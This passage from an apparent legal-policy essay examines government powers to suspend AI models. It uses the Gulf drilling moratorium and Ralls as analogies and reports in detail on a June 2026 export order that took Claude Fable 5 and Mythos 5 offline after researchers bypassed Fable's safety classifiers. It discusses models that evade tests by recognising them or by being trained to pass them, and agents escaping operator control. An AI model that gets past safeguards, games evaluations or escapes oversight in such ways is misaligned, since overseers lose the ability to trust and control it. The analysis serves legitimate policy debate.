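Feldman objected more broadly to treating every rig as dangerous because one had failed, asking, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Nine years later the FAA grounded the whole 737 MAX series because two had crashed, but it could point to a design that they shared. The Interior Department had less direct evidence of a common weakness. It concerned shear rams, the blades that cut the drill pipe so that the crew can seal a well that is out of control. In one study, the shear rams on three of six rigs had failed a test at a given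 pressure. Feldman couldn't see how this supported a ban that began at 500 feet. His criticism of the cutoff seems fair, but if half the rigs in a small sample fail a test of their last defence, that is a reason to inspect the others before they drill further.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) criticized the judge for not recognizing the emergency. He did write, however, that a suspension could outweigh the economic harm if it followed from a rational reading of the evidence. The department would have had a much stronger case if it had described its experts' views accurately and explained its depth limit.

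### Why the department could issue the same order again

On the day of the ruling, Salazar announced that he would issue a new moratorium. His department told the operators of the 33 wells that the old one had no legal effect for the time being. But six days after the ruling, an assistant secretary told industry representatives that a second moratorium was coming, and one person there took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting. On July 12 Salazar replaced the May order with one that had the same scope and substance but came with a fuller explanation and much more evidence.

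Feldman later held the department in contempt of court and awarded the companies about $530,000 in fees and costs. In April 2013 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, reversed him by two votes to one. Southwick (2013), writing for the majority in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, explained that a party commits contempt by violating a definite and specific order. Feldman's (2010) injunction prohibited the department from enforcing the moratorium "dated May 28, 2010" and the notice that implemented it, but not from imposing a new moratorium, even an identical one. Feldman had found that the department failed to explain its decision, and the department could correct that by explaining it. Southwick added that it would have been "a very different case" if Feldman had ruled that the department lacked the power to impose a moratorium at all. Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented because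 she thought the decision would encourage parties to find creative ways around court orders. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in December 2013, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Jewell* (2013).

If an AI provider wins its case because an agency explained a shutdown badly, the agency can likewise write a better explanation and shut the model down again. That may be the right outcome if the danger is real, but the provider should argue early that the agency lacks the power to act, since a ruling on that ground is harder to get around.

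Timing would matter more with AI than it did in the Gulf. The appeals court refused to put Feldman's ruling on hold in July 2010 partly because no rig seemed about to start drilling. Restarting a rig is slow and expensive, so the government had time to prepare its second order. But a provider could put a hosted model back online within minutes of a favourable ruling. If an agency has explained a shutdown badly, a judge might therefore do better to leave the shutdown in force for a few days and give the agency a deadline to supply its reasons, at least if the evidence suggests that many people could die.

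### Counting the lost jobs

Estimates of how many jobs were lost to the moratorium differ widely. Perez cites a 2018 article by the legal writer Amanda Hale that put the loss at roughly 60,000 on the Gulf Coast. The Interior Department's early estimate was nearly 23,000, according to the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship's *Senate Hearing 111-1172* (2014). In September 2010, several federal agencies lowered this to between 8,000 and 12,000 temporary losses in *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010).

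The early estimate assumed the drilling companies would dismiss everyone. The agencies asked rig operators and learned that most had kept their crews. Average employment on the rigs fell by about 2,000, and spending by drilling operators was expected to fall by $1.8 billion over six months. The agencies then estimated how many other jobs this spending supported, but assumed the knock-on effect would be only 40 to 60 percent of its usual size. Knowledge Problem's *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium* pointed out that without this assumption the result would have been close to 20,000 jobs. Kreutzer (2010), in *Gulf Job-Losses Hocus-Pocus*, thought consistent reasoning would give 20,000 to 40,000.

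The employment records fit the lower figures better. By mid-September, only 820 continuing unemployment claims in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas named the moratorium as the cause, though self-employed people could not claim. A later study, *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, found that employment and wages had risen in Louisiana's oil-dependent parishes. That result includes jobs created by the clean-up, so it can't show that the moratorium was harmless. The figure of 60,000 is hard to reconcile with fewer than 10,000 workers on the affected rigs, unless it includes a long slump in drilling after the moratorium ended. But Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf, permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

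A court reviewing an AI shutdown in its first week would have only forecasts of the losses, like the early ones, and many would come from the companies losing money. The court should probably discount the highest figures, but it shouldn't expect the losses to end when the order does.

### Who pays when a stop is mistaken

If an agency stopped a model for three months and then learned that the testers had misread its output, the provider would probably turn to the Fifth Amendment's takings clause, because federal law largely rules out suing over an official's discretionary decision. The clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. A takings claim does not depend on whether the official made a mistake, so the government may owe nothing for a mistaken shutdown, even though it may owe money for a seizure that was entirely justified.

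The main obstacle for the provider is an emergency exception, which the U.S. Supreme Court applied in *United States v. Caltex* (1952). In late December 1941, as Japanese forces closed in on Manila, the U.S. Army destroyed the oil terminals of Caltex and other companies there to keep them out of enemy hands. After the war, the government paid for the fuel and vehicles the Army had used or destroyed, but refused to pay for the terminals. The Court ruled for the government by seven votes to two. It relied partly on an old common-law rule that in imminent peril, such as a fire threatening a whole town, the state may destroy a few people's property to save many others without compensating the owners. Justices Black and Douglas dissented, and Douglas argued that when the government takes one person's property for the common good, the public should bear the cost.

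An agency that shut down a model to prevent mass deaths would certainly cite *Caltex*. But nobody in that case doubted the Japanese army was coming, so it doesn't settle what happens if the danger turns out not to have been real. The Chicago inspectors of 1908 would have had to pay for the poultry if they couldn't prove it was rotten. A provider could argue that the emergency exception should likewise require a real emergency, and the government would answer that officials can act only on what they know at the time.

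Even without the exception, the provider would have difficulty proving a taking. During the Second World War, the government ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their workers could move to more useful mines. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not a taking, because the government had neither occupied nor used the mines. For most restrictions on the use of property, courts now weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A short suspension that leaves the weights with the provider would probably not be a taking. The claim would be stronger if the agency deleted the weights, or took the model off the market and then used it for its own purposes.

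The service companies in the Gulf would have had an even weaker claim, since the government had not touched their ships. BP set up a $100 million charitable fund in July 2010 for rig workers put out of work by the moratorium, according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. Lawmakers could require frontier AI developers to pay a levy into a similar fund, which could compensate providers and their customers if a hearing found that the trigger had not been met. The official signing the order would then have less reason to hesitate over the cost, and a company stopped because of a rival's failure would not have to bear the whole loss. Perez found that existing AI instruments do not settle who is liable for a wrongful stop.

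### When one model's failure should stop others

The 737-9 had not crashed, but it shared the suspect design. The nearest equivalent in AI is a group of products that run on the same weights. If one of them gives working instructions for a pathogen, the others probably can too unless their filters are better. An agency could reasonably stop them all until it has checked them.

Models from different companies are more like the other rigs in the Gulf. They may have similar training methods and abilities, but one company's failure isn't enough to show that another's safeguards are broken. An AI agency has an advantage over the Interior Department, because testers can try the same prompts on every comparable model within hours. The agency could stop the first model at once, require rival providers to let it run the test the same day, and extend the order to any model that fails. Testing works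 less well for loss of control. A model might misbehave only rarely, or behave well because it recognizes the test, so a pass would be weak evidence of safety. If the first model had escaped its operators' control and others had gone through similar training, a short pause for all of them would be easier to defend.

The Interior Department had another reason for a general halt, which it did not explain properly until July. The ships and equipment for containing a spill were all in use at BP's well, so a second blowout would have been much harder to fight, however well its operator had behaved. Similarly, if the few people able to contain a runaway AI agent were already working on one, a second escape would be more dangerous. That would justify temporarily restricting similar agents without any finding that they are defective.

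The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash gave it something to compare with the first. With an AI system that could help kill millions of people, or that humans might never regain control of, an agency can't wait for a second disaster and may not survive the first. It would have to treat test results and near misses as seriously as the FAA eventually treated evidence from the crashes, and it would sometimes stop safe models. Those mistakes are worth accepting if the stops are short and there is a clear way to end them.

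### Writing the conditions of return into the order

The May 2010 moratorium had an end date but no conditions, so even a careful operator could do nothing to resume drilling early. The July order was due to end on November 30 but could end earlier if the department found that drilling safety, well containment and spill response had improved enough. It also required officials to report by October 31 on whether to change the moratorium. Salazar lifted it on October 12, seven weeks early. The 737 MAX order had no end date and set only a general standard for lifting it, that an emergency no longer required the prohibition. Boeing and the airlines did not see detailed conditions, even in draft, until August 2020.

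An AI shutdown order could combine the better features of these shutdowns. The agency often won't know the full remedy on the first day, but it can say which test the model failed, what result it would accept, and who will rerun the test. It can let the provider run the model in isolation to find the fault, as the FAA allowed test flights, and promise to answer within a fixed time once the provider submits its evidence. A judge at the later hearing would then have something definite to examine, and the agency would find it harder to keep adding demands.

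Proving that an AI model is fixed is harder than proving that an aircraft is. Boeing's engineers could trace a dive to a sensor and a piece of software. AI developers often can't say which part of a model produces a dangerous behaviour, so they retrain the model or add a filter, then check whether the behaviour is gone. A provider that knew the exact test could also train the model to pass it without removing the danger. The order should therefore describe the kind of test and the required result, while independent evaluators keep some questions secret. For a narrow failure, such as one known way around a filter, passing the test might be enough. After a loss of control, the agency could let the model return in stages, first in isolation and then with a few customers and limited tools.

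The order should also specify how to stop safely. In July 2013 a train crew parked an oil train on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. A fire broke out in the locomotive that night, and firefighters shut down the engine, following the railway's instructions. With the engine off, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Perez points out that a halted AI agent likewise leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent. An agency that stops such an agent should require the provider to find and cancel them, or the harm may continue after the servers are off.

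Some dangers can be removed without taking the product out of service. In December 2023 the American road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas because of their Autosteer feature, and Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update while the cars stayed on the road. A provider can update a hosted model just as easily, so an agency could sometimes order the provider to add a filter instead of shutting the model down.

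## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 an American export-control order took a leading AI model off the market three days after its release, without a hearing before or afterwards. Anthropic had released the model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, so the case for selling Fable 5 depended on those classifiers. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of American export controls to restrict a specific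 frontier model.

### From release to return

- June 9: Anthropic released Fable 5.
- June 11: Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, as Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
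- June 12, 1 p.m. Eastern Time: The government telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios.
- June 12, 5:21 p.m.: Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence.
- June 12, 9:59 p.m.: Fable 5 stopped answering. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, recorded the time with a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute.
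- June 15: Senior Anthropic engineers met officials at the Commerce Department.
- June 26: Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again.
- June 30: Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.
- July 1: Fable 5 returned worldwide.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* cites a Politico report that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to take Fable down voluntarily, and quotes a White House official calling the export controls "a last resort". People close to Anthropic told reporters that the 1 p.m. call included no details of the threat, and that the government had never indicated before that day that it considered Fable's export dangerous. Both accounts could be partly true, because officials may have argued with Anthropic for hours without giving it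 anything it could test.

The 90 minutes ended at 2:30. Lutnick's letter arrived almost three hours later, and the model ran for another four and a half hours. Engineers could probably have used those hours to rerun Amazon's test with officials watching.

### Why an order about foreigners switched the models off for everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or letting a foreign national anywhere in the world use it, but did not require the company to switch the models off. American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A foreigner here means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

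Anthropic therefore couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. A Canadian engineer working in Seattle looks like any other customer, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Verification was even harder for business customers, whose software sends requests on behalf of employees Anthropic never sees. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The only safe way to comply that night was to withdraw both models from everyone. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

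The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers who would have to fix the problem.

Cutting off Mythos 5 because of this bypass made even less sense. Its users were vetted organizations that already had the model with some safeguards lifted, so a way around Fable's filters gave them little they lacked. The government was separately worried about which organizations had access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the government had learned a few weeks earlier that Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to a foreign telecommunications company that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off that customer when asked. Lutnick could have dealt with this worry on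 June 12 by naming the organizations that could keep the model, as he did on June 26. His letter that day exempted the approved partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

### What the bypass proved

Amazon's researchers had found that certain requests got Fable to do security work that its classifiers should have diverted. The government's supporters described the flaw as grave. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, wrote that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that other companies' models raised no similar concern because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

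Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the bypass narrow. In a demonstration the company watched, Fable found a few minor software flaws, all already known, and the company claimed that other public models could find them without a bypass. The government had given the company only verbal evidence. Testers inside and outside Anthropic had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly unlocks a model's dangerous abilities.

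These claims come from an interested party, but some outsiders agreed with them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had made the kind of requests defenders ordinarily make of an AI model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Jassy's warning was also broader than the order, since he told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model.

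The government's better argument is that a small bypass two days after launch could be a sign of a larger one. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so anyone who got fully past the classifiers would have the abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release without safeguards. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, and relied on monitoring to catch the attackers.

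But that argument would have been just as strong on June 8. The government had helped test the safeguards, and Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. An agency that changes its mind three days later should be able to say what it has learned since, and a few minor flaws that other models can also find are weak new evidence. The evidence seems enough to justify a pause of a day or two while testers looked for something worse. If they found nothing, it did not justify keeping the model offline for eighteen days.

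### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets its Bureau of Industry and Security inform a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter.

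The regulation concerns specific countries, but the order covered all foreigners, including allied governments. A larger problem is that both grounds require an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Bureau advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that most members thought existing law did not cover it.

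The government could argue that foreigners can extract a model's abilities through distillation, or training another model on its answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review considers this argument weak because, under the export rules, giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can reverse-engineer the source code from it.

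Rozenshtein considers a different theory, that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information necessary for developing or using cyberattack tools. This could justify controlling those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate them from harmless ones. The legal question therefore still depends on the disputed facts about the bypass. Rozenshtein calls the order's legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground".

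### Notice, appeal and court review under export law

An "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without the delay of making a public rule, but it was not designed for a company that wants to contest the facts. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs the Bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require it, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments do review export licence applications, so more departments would have examined an application from Anthropic to bring the models back than had examined the order that took them offline.

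In a letter to Lutnick, four House members, two from each party, asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believed the 2018 Act required before the department controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the concern and a chance to fix the problem, what would lead the department to lift the order, and who would decide.

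The export regulations allow an appeal, but it goes to the Under Secretary, and the Bureau's action stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. Kessler, the Under Secretary, had taken part in the talks with Anthropic before the order, so he would have been reviewing a decision he had helped to make.

The order was also harder to challenge in court than the Gulf drilling moratorium. Companies fought the moratorium under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from that kind of review. Anthropic would probably have had to argue that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution.

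Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated rather than suing. Its customer Legion LegalTech, which had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Courts normally stop hearing a case once there is nothing left to decide, with an exception for short disputes likely to recur between the same parties. An agency that lifts its order within three weeks may therefore never have to defend it in court.

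### Other powers, and what Executive Order 14409 allowed

The government had other statutes available, though none was much better suited to ordering a shutdown. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo written before the episode, ranks the Defense Production Act as the most promising. The Act lets the President tell companies which contracts to fill first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It also lets him demand information, a power that a 2023 executive order used to collect safety test results from AI developers. Using the allocation power to keep a model off the market would be a stretch, because no government had used that power since the Cold War. The authorization described in the memo also ran only until September 2025, so any later use depended on Congress having renewed it.

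The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the President to block many dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. The Treasury already uses it to stop American companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the Act contains an exception for "informational materials", which might cover a model's answers, and Harvard Law Review considers the Act an even weaker basis than export law.

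These powers would do little about an open-weight model. Export rules generally do not cover software that its maker has published without restrictions on sharing. The government could act against Anthropic partly because Anthropic had kept its weights private.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on frontier AI ten days before Lutnick's letter. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Perez quotes its statement that nothing in the relevant section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This language limits only what that section authorizes, so it gave Lutnick no power to stop a model but did not forbid him from using export law.

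Officials nevertheless accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the executive order, Axios reported. The order's procedure was voluntary and did not exist yet, so it is hard to see how a company could have broken it. The agencies had until August 1 to work out which models it would cover, and that date passed without a publicly confirmed framework, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). In July, Kessler, the head of export control, told the House committee that companies now knew the Bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the order's pathway, so developers will not regard the pathway as entirely voluntary.

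### How the order does on the Mathews test

A court would first have to find that Anthropic lost liberty or property. The government would argue that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners, a principle American courts have long accepted. Anthropic could reply that it lost its American customers too, and that officials knew this would happen because that afternoon they had demanded that it take both models down completely.

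The private interest was large. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public and lost its two most capable products while its competitors kept theirs. It could still sell its older models, so its survival was probably not at stake in the first week or two. Some customers may have been worse off, and nobody had consulted them beforehand. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* cites British lawmakers who pointed out that Fable's users at the time included hospitals and researchers.

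The risk of error was also high, partly because the notice was poor. In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence without explaining it, while the argument by phone was about Amazon's bypass. Anthropic answered the point about the bypass, but it couldn't answer the one about military intelligence without knowing which users or uses the officials had in mind.

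More procedure would have been useful and easy to provide. The central factual question was whether Fable did something under the bypass that other available models would not do, and testers could have given several models the same task and compared the results within hours. An opinion from someone outside the dispute would also have helped. In *Mallen*, a grand jury had already found probable cause against the banker, but here the Commerce Department made the accusation, decided the case, negotiated the settlement and judged the fix. Kessler testified that the order was "based on our evaluation" of the risks and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the same department. The government has not published an evaluation from before June 12.

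Anthropic also had some reason to doubt that officials were impartial, because the Pentagon had blacklisted it earlier that year in a dispute over military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was unrelated, and Amazon had no obvious reason to exaggerate because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. But these doubts resemble Justice Jackson's worry in the Nutrilite case that officials who can act first may use that power to punish a company. A reasoned decision by someone outside the department would have helped address them.

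Issuing the order before a hearing was probably constitutional, if the department had the power to issue it, because the government has a strong interest in stopping serious cyberattacks and Anthropic did get to argue its case by telephone. Keeping the order in force for eighteen days without setting a hearing date is much harder to defend. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down a fifteen-day suspension in *Barchi* because state law did not ensure a prompt decision. Judges usually defer more to the government on national security, but that mainly justifies protecting sensitive evidence, which the department could have done by holding a closed hearing.

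### What Anthropic agreed to in return

By June 16 the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. The eventual settlement required less. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI called it "extraordinarily strong", as Spencer Fane reports.

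Blocking a known technique is a sensible condition for restoring a model taken offline over a single known flaw, but it doesn't show how the model would resist a new technique. The fix also had a drawback for users. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic acknowledged some routine coding requests would now go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future frontier models, share information about jailbreaks quickly, reserve computing power for joint research, and work on release protocols. Even if these are good ideas, a judge at a hearing about Fable's filters could hardly have ordered most of them, because they had little to do with whether Fable was safe to run. A company that is losing customers every day will agree to a lot to get its product back, so an order that doesn't state the conditions for restoring the product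 gives the agency a strong bargaining position on unrelated matters.

Anthropic still faced uncertainty after the settlement because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not say what changes would count or how he would decide.

### The case for the order

Even so, the government acted quickly. The shutdown came about a day after Jassy's warning, and officials spent much of that time trying to get Anthropic to act voluntarily. If an attacker had widened the bypass that weekend and used the model against hospitals or banks, few people would have accepted a pending hearing as an excuse for leaving the model online. The order left the weights intact, so it could be reversed within a day, and the government did reverse it in stages once it was satisfied. Fable also came back with better protection against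 the technique that had caused the alarm.

Some critics of the order accept part of this. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that there had been no real jailbreak, but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked. He argued that the White House needs the power to demand this for a good reason and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a fair and transparent process that Congress has written into law.

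This defence works well for June 12 but less well for each day that followed. If the report had been about a pathogen that could kill millions, or a model escaping its operators' control, an immediate stop on disputed evidence would have been right, but the government would still have owed Anthropic a quick answer about whether the evidence was sound. An open-ended stop based on a mistake also makes the power harder to use again, because companies and allies will be less inclined to believe the next warning.

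### Proposals for a better procedure

*Transformer*'s "Mythos and Fable can make us all safer" objected that the administration had used the "least answerable instrument" it had. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes a more answerable process. The government would give the company written notice and disclose the jailbreak to it in confidence. The company would then have a defined period to respond and fix its safeguards, and it could appeal. If the fix failed, officials would first restrict the dangerous behaviour or limit access to vetted users, and would order a general shutdown only as a last step. A standard scale for rating jailbreaks would give the phrase "severe risk" a consistent meaning.

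This would have suited the Fable case, in which the company was willing to talk and the flaw had a technical fix. It is too slow for an attack already under way, and Maldonado makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophe. It then matters a great deal who decides whether the exception applies, because an agency in a hurry will nearly always believe that it does. The exception would be safer if the law required a listed test result before an agency could invoke it and required a judge to review the decision within days.

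Maldonado also wants the government to show that a dangerous ability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign systems before it restricts an American hosted model. If Anthropic was right about other models, this rule would have ended the dispute on the first day. But a strict version could protect several dangerous models at once, since each provider would cite the others' models. A hosted model with hundreds of millions of users may also add substantial danger even if a few experts can get the same help elsewhere. It would be better to treat availability as important evidence than as a complete defence.

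On August 3, according to Spencer Fane, a group of senators including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner asked the administration what standards and legal powers it would use to impose restrictions, which agencies would decide, how it would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and how a company could challenge a restriction. They gave it 30 days to send an unclassified reply. By then Congress also had before it the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would create a separate shutdown power.

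### A stop by request

On June 26, the day Lutnick let some organizations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step and released the model generally in July. Perez notes that OpenAI complied under protest, and traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements that began with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

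The request affected ordinary customers much as a short suspension would have, but it left nothing to appeal, because there was no order for a judge to set aside and no finding for OpenAI or anyone else to dispute. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic after officials failed to get a voluntary withdrawal. If it had complied and then sued, it would have had to prove that the request was really a threat, while depending on the same officials for its next release. Customers who were not on the list had even less to challenge, since OpenAI was free to choose whom to sell to.

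Requests are still useful because they are quicker than orders, and a company that agrees to wait a week may prevent a public fight over weak evidence. Congress could keep these advantages by requiring that any official request to delay or withdraw a model be in writing, with reasons, and expire after perhaps two weeks unless the agency turns it into an order that a court can review.

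## Secret evidence in national security orders, from Ralls to Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon

An agency that has to explain a shutdown may have reasons it can't safely make public. An intercepted message might show that a terrorist group is using the model, and disclosing it would alert the group to the surveillance. Anyone who read the court file could learn how to make a pathogen spread more easily if it included a transcript of the model explaining the method. Evaluators also have to keep some of their test questions from developers. Yet a provider can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. Anthropic had that problem in June, when the export order cited foreign military intelligence without explaining the danger.

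The pathogen transcript is the easiest to handle. The provider could probably produce the same transcript from its own copy of the model, so the agency loses little by sharing it, and the court can seal the file to keep it from everyone else. Test questions have to stay hidden from the provider, but a neutral expert can check them. Intelligence reports are the hardest, because the agency may not trust the provider with them, or may have got them from an ally who insisted on secrecy.

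### A wind farm near a Navy site

In March 2012 Ralls Corporation bought several wind farm projects in Oregon, close to a Navy training site. Ralls was an American company, but its two owners were Chinese nationals with senior posts at a Chinese manufacturer. Ralls notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases for security risks, only after the deal had closed. The committee ordered construction to stop that summer, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects in September, both without showing the company any evidence.

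The statute made the president's decision final, but the trial judge held that Ralls could still claim a denial of due process. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia then dismissed that claim, finding that Ralls had no protected interest and had in any case received enough process. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed the dismissal in July 2014. Henderson (2014), writing for the court in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S*, reasoned that Ralls had owned the projects under state law since the deal closed, and had not given up its rights by buying something the president might later make it sell. Ralls had been free to send officials whatever it liked, but it couldn't address concerns that nobody had described to it.

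According to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, the government owed Ralls notice of the decision, the unclassified information behind it, and a chance to rebut it. Ralls did not win access to classified evidence. The ruling still changed a good deal, because the government had typically shared nothing about its reasons, classified or not, according to another firm, Morgan Lewis.

The ruling is limited to protecting property a company already owns. Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) pointed out that most buyers notify the committee before closing, when they don't yet own anything outright. A model still waiting for the government's approval resembles such a pending deal, so this limit matters for AI.

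*Ralls* also leaves the government to decide what is classified. If an agency classified every document about a model, it could give the provider proper notice but no evidence to rebut. The case also offers little guidance on orders that must be issued within hours, because the president acted about six months after the purchase.

### An Iranian bank in London

In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered financial firms in the United Kingdom to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because it believed the bank's services were helping Iran's nuclear programme. The bank got no warning, and the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 did not expressly require any. The Act had three other safeguards, according to the law firm RFB Legal: the order lapsed unless Parliament approved it within 28 days, it had to be proportionate, and anyone affected could ask the High Court to set it aside. According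 to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, the trial judge thought this was enough because the bank could make its case before Parliament voted and then again in court.

In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Treasury should have heard the bank before making an order against it. British judges presume that an authority must hear a person before using a power against them, unless the statute excludes this or the circumstances make it impractical. Lord Sumption called this one of the oldest principles of public law for anyone facing a "draconian statutory power", New Law Journal reported. The order singled out the bank, took effect almost at once and could do lasting damage to its business, and the Treasury could practicably have asked for the bank's side first. The court also held that a vote in Parliament weeks later did not make up for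 the lack of a hearing.

The court also found the order itself unlawful, by five votes to four. The majority thought the Treasury had failed to justify acting against this bank while leaving alone others that posed a similar risk. An agency that stopped one company's model on secret evidence while letting competitors run comparable models would have to answer the same objection.

Advance notice does harm when the recipient can use it to defeat the order. Someone financing terrorism could empty an account in minutes. The provider of a hosted model can usually do little with an hour's warning except contest the order. But a developer that had threatened to publish its model's weights could do so in that hour, and an agent that had escaped its operators' control might read a warning sent through the company's own systems. An agency could justify withholding notice in those cases until the order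 took effect, though it would still owe an explanation immediately afterwards.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic's 2026 suits against the Pentagon are the most recent test of these rules on an AI company. The dispute arose from limits on military use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, not from catastrophic risk, and nobody ordered the company to switch a model off. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

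The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts what followed. On February 24 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier through which someone might compromise government systems.

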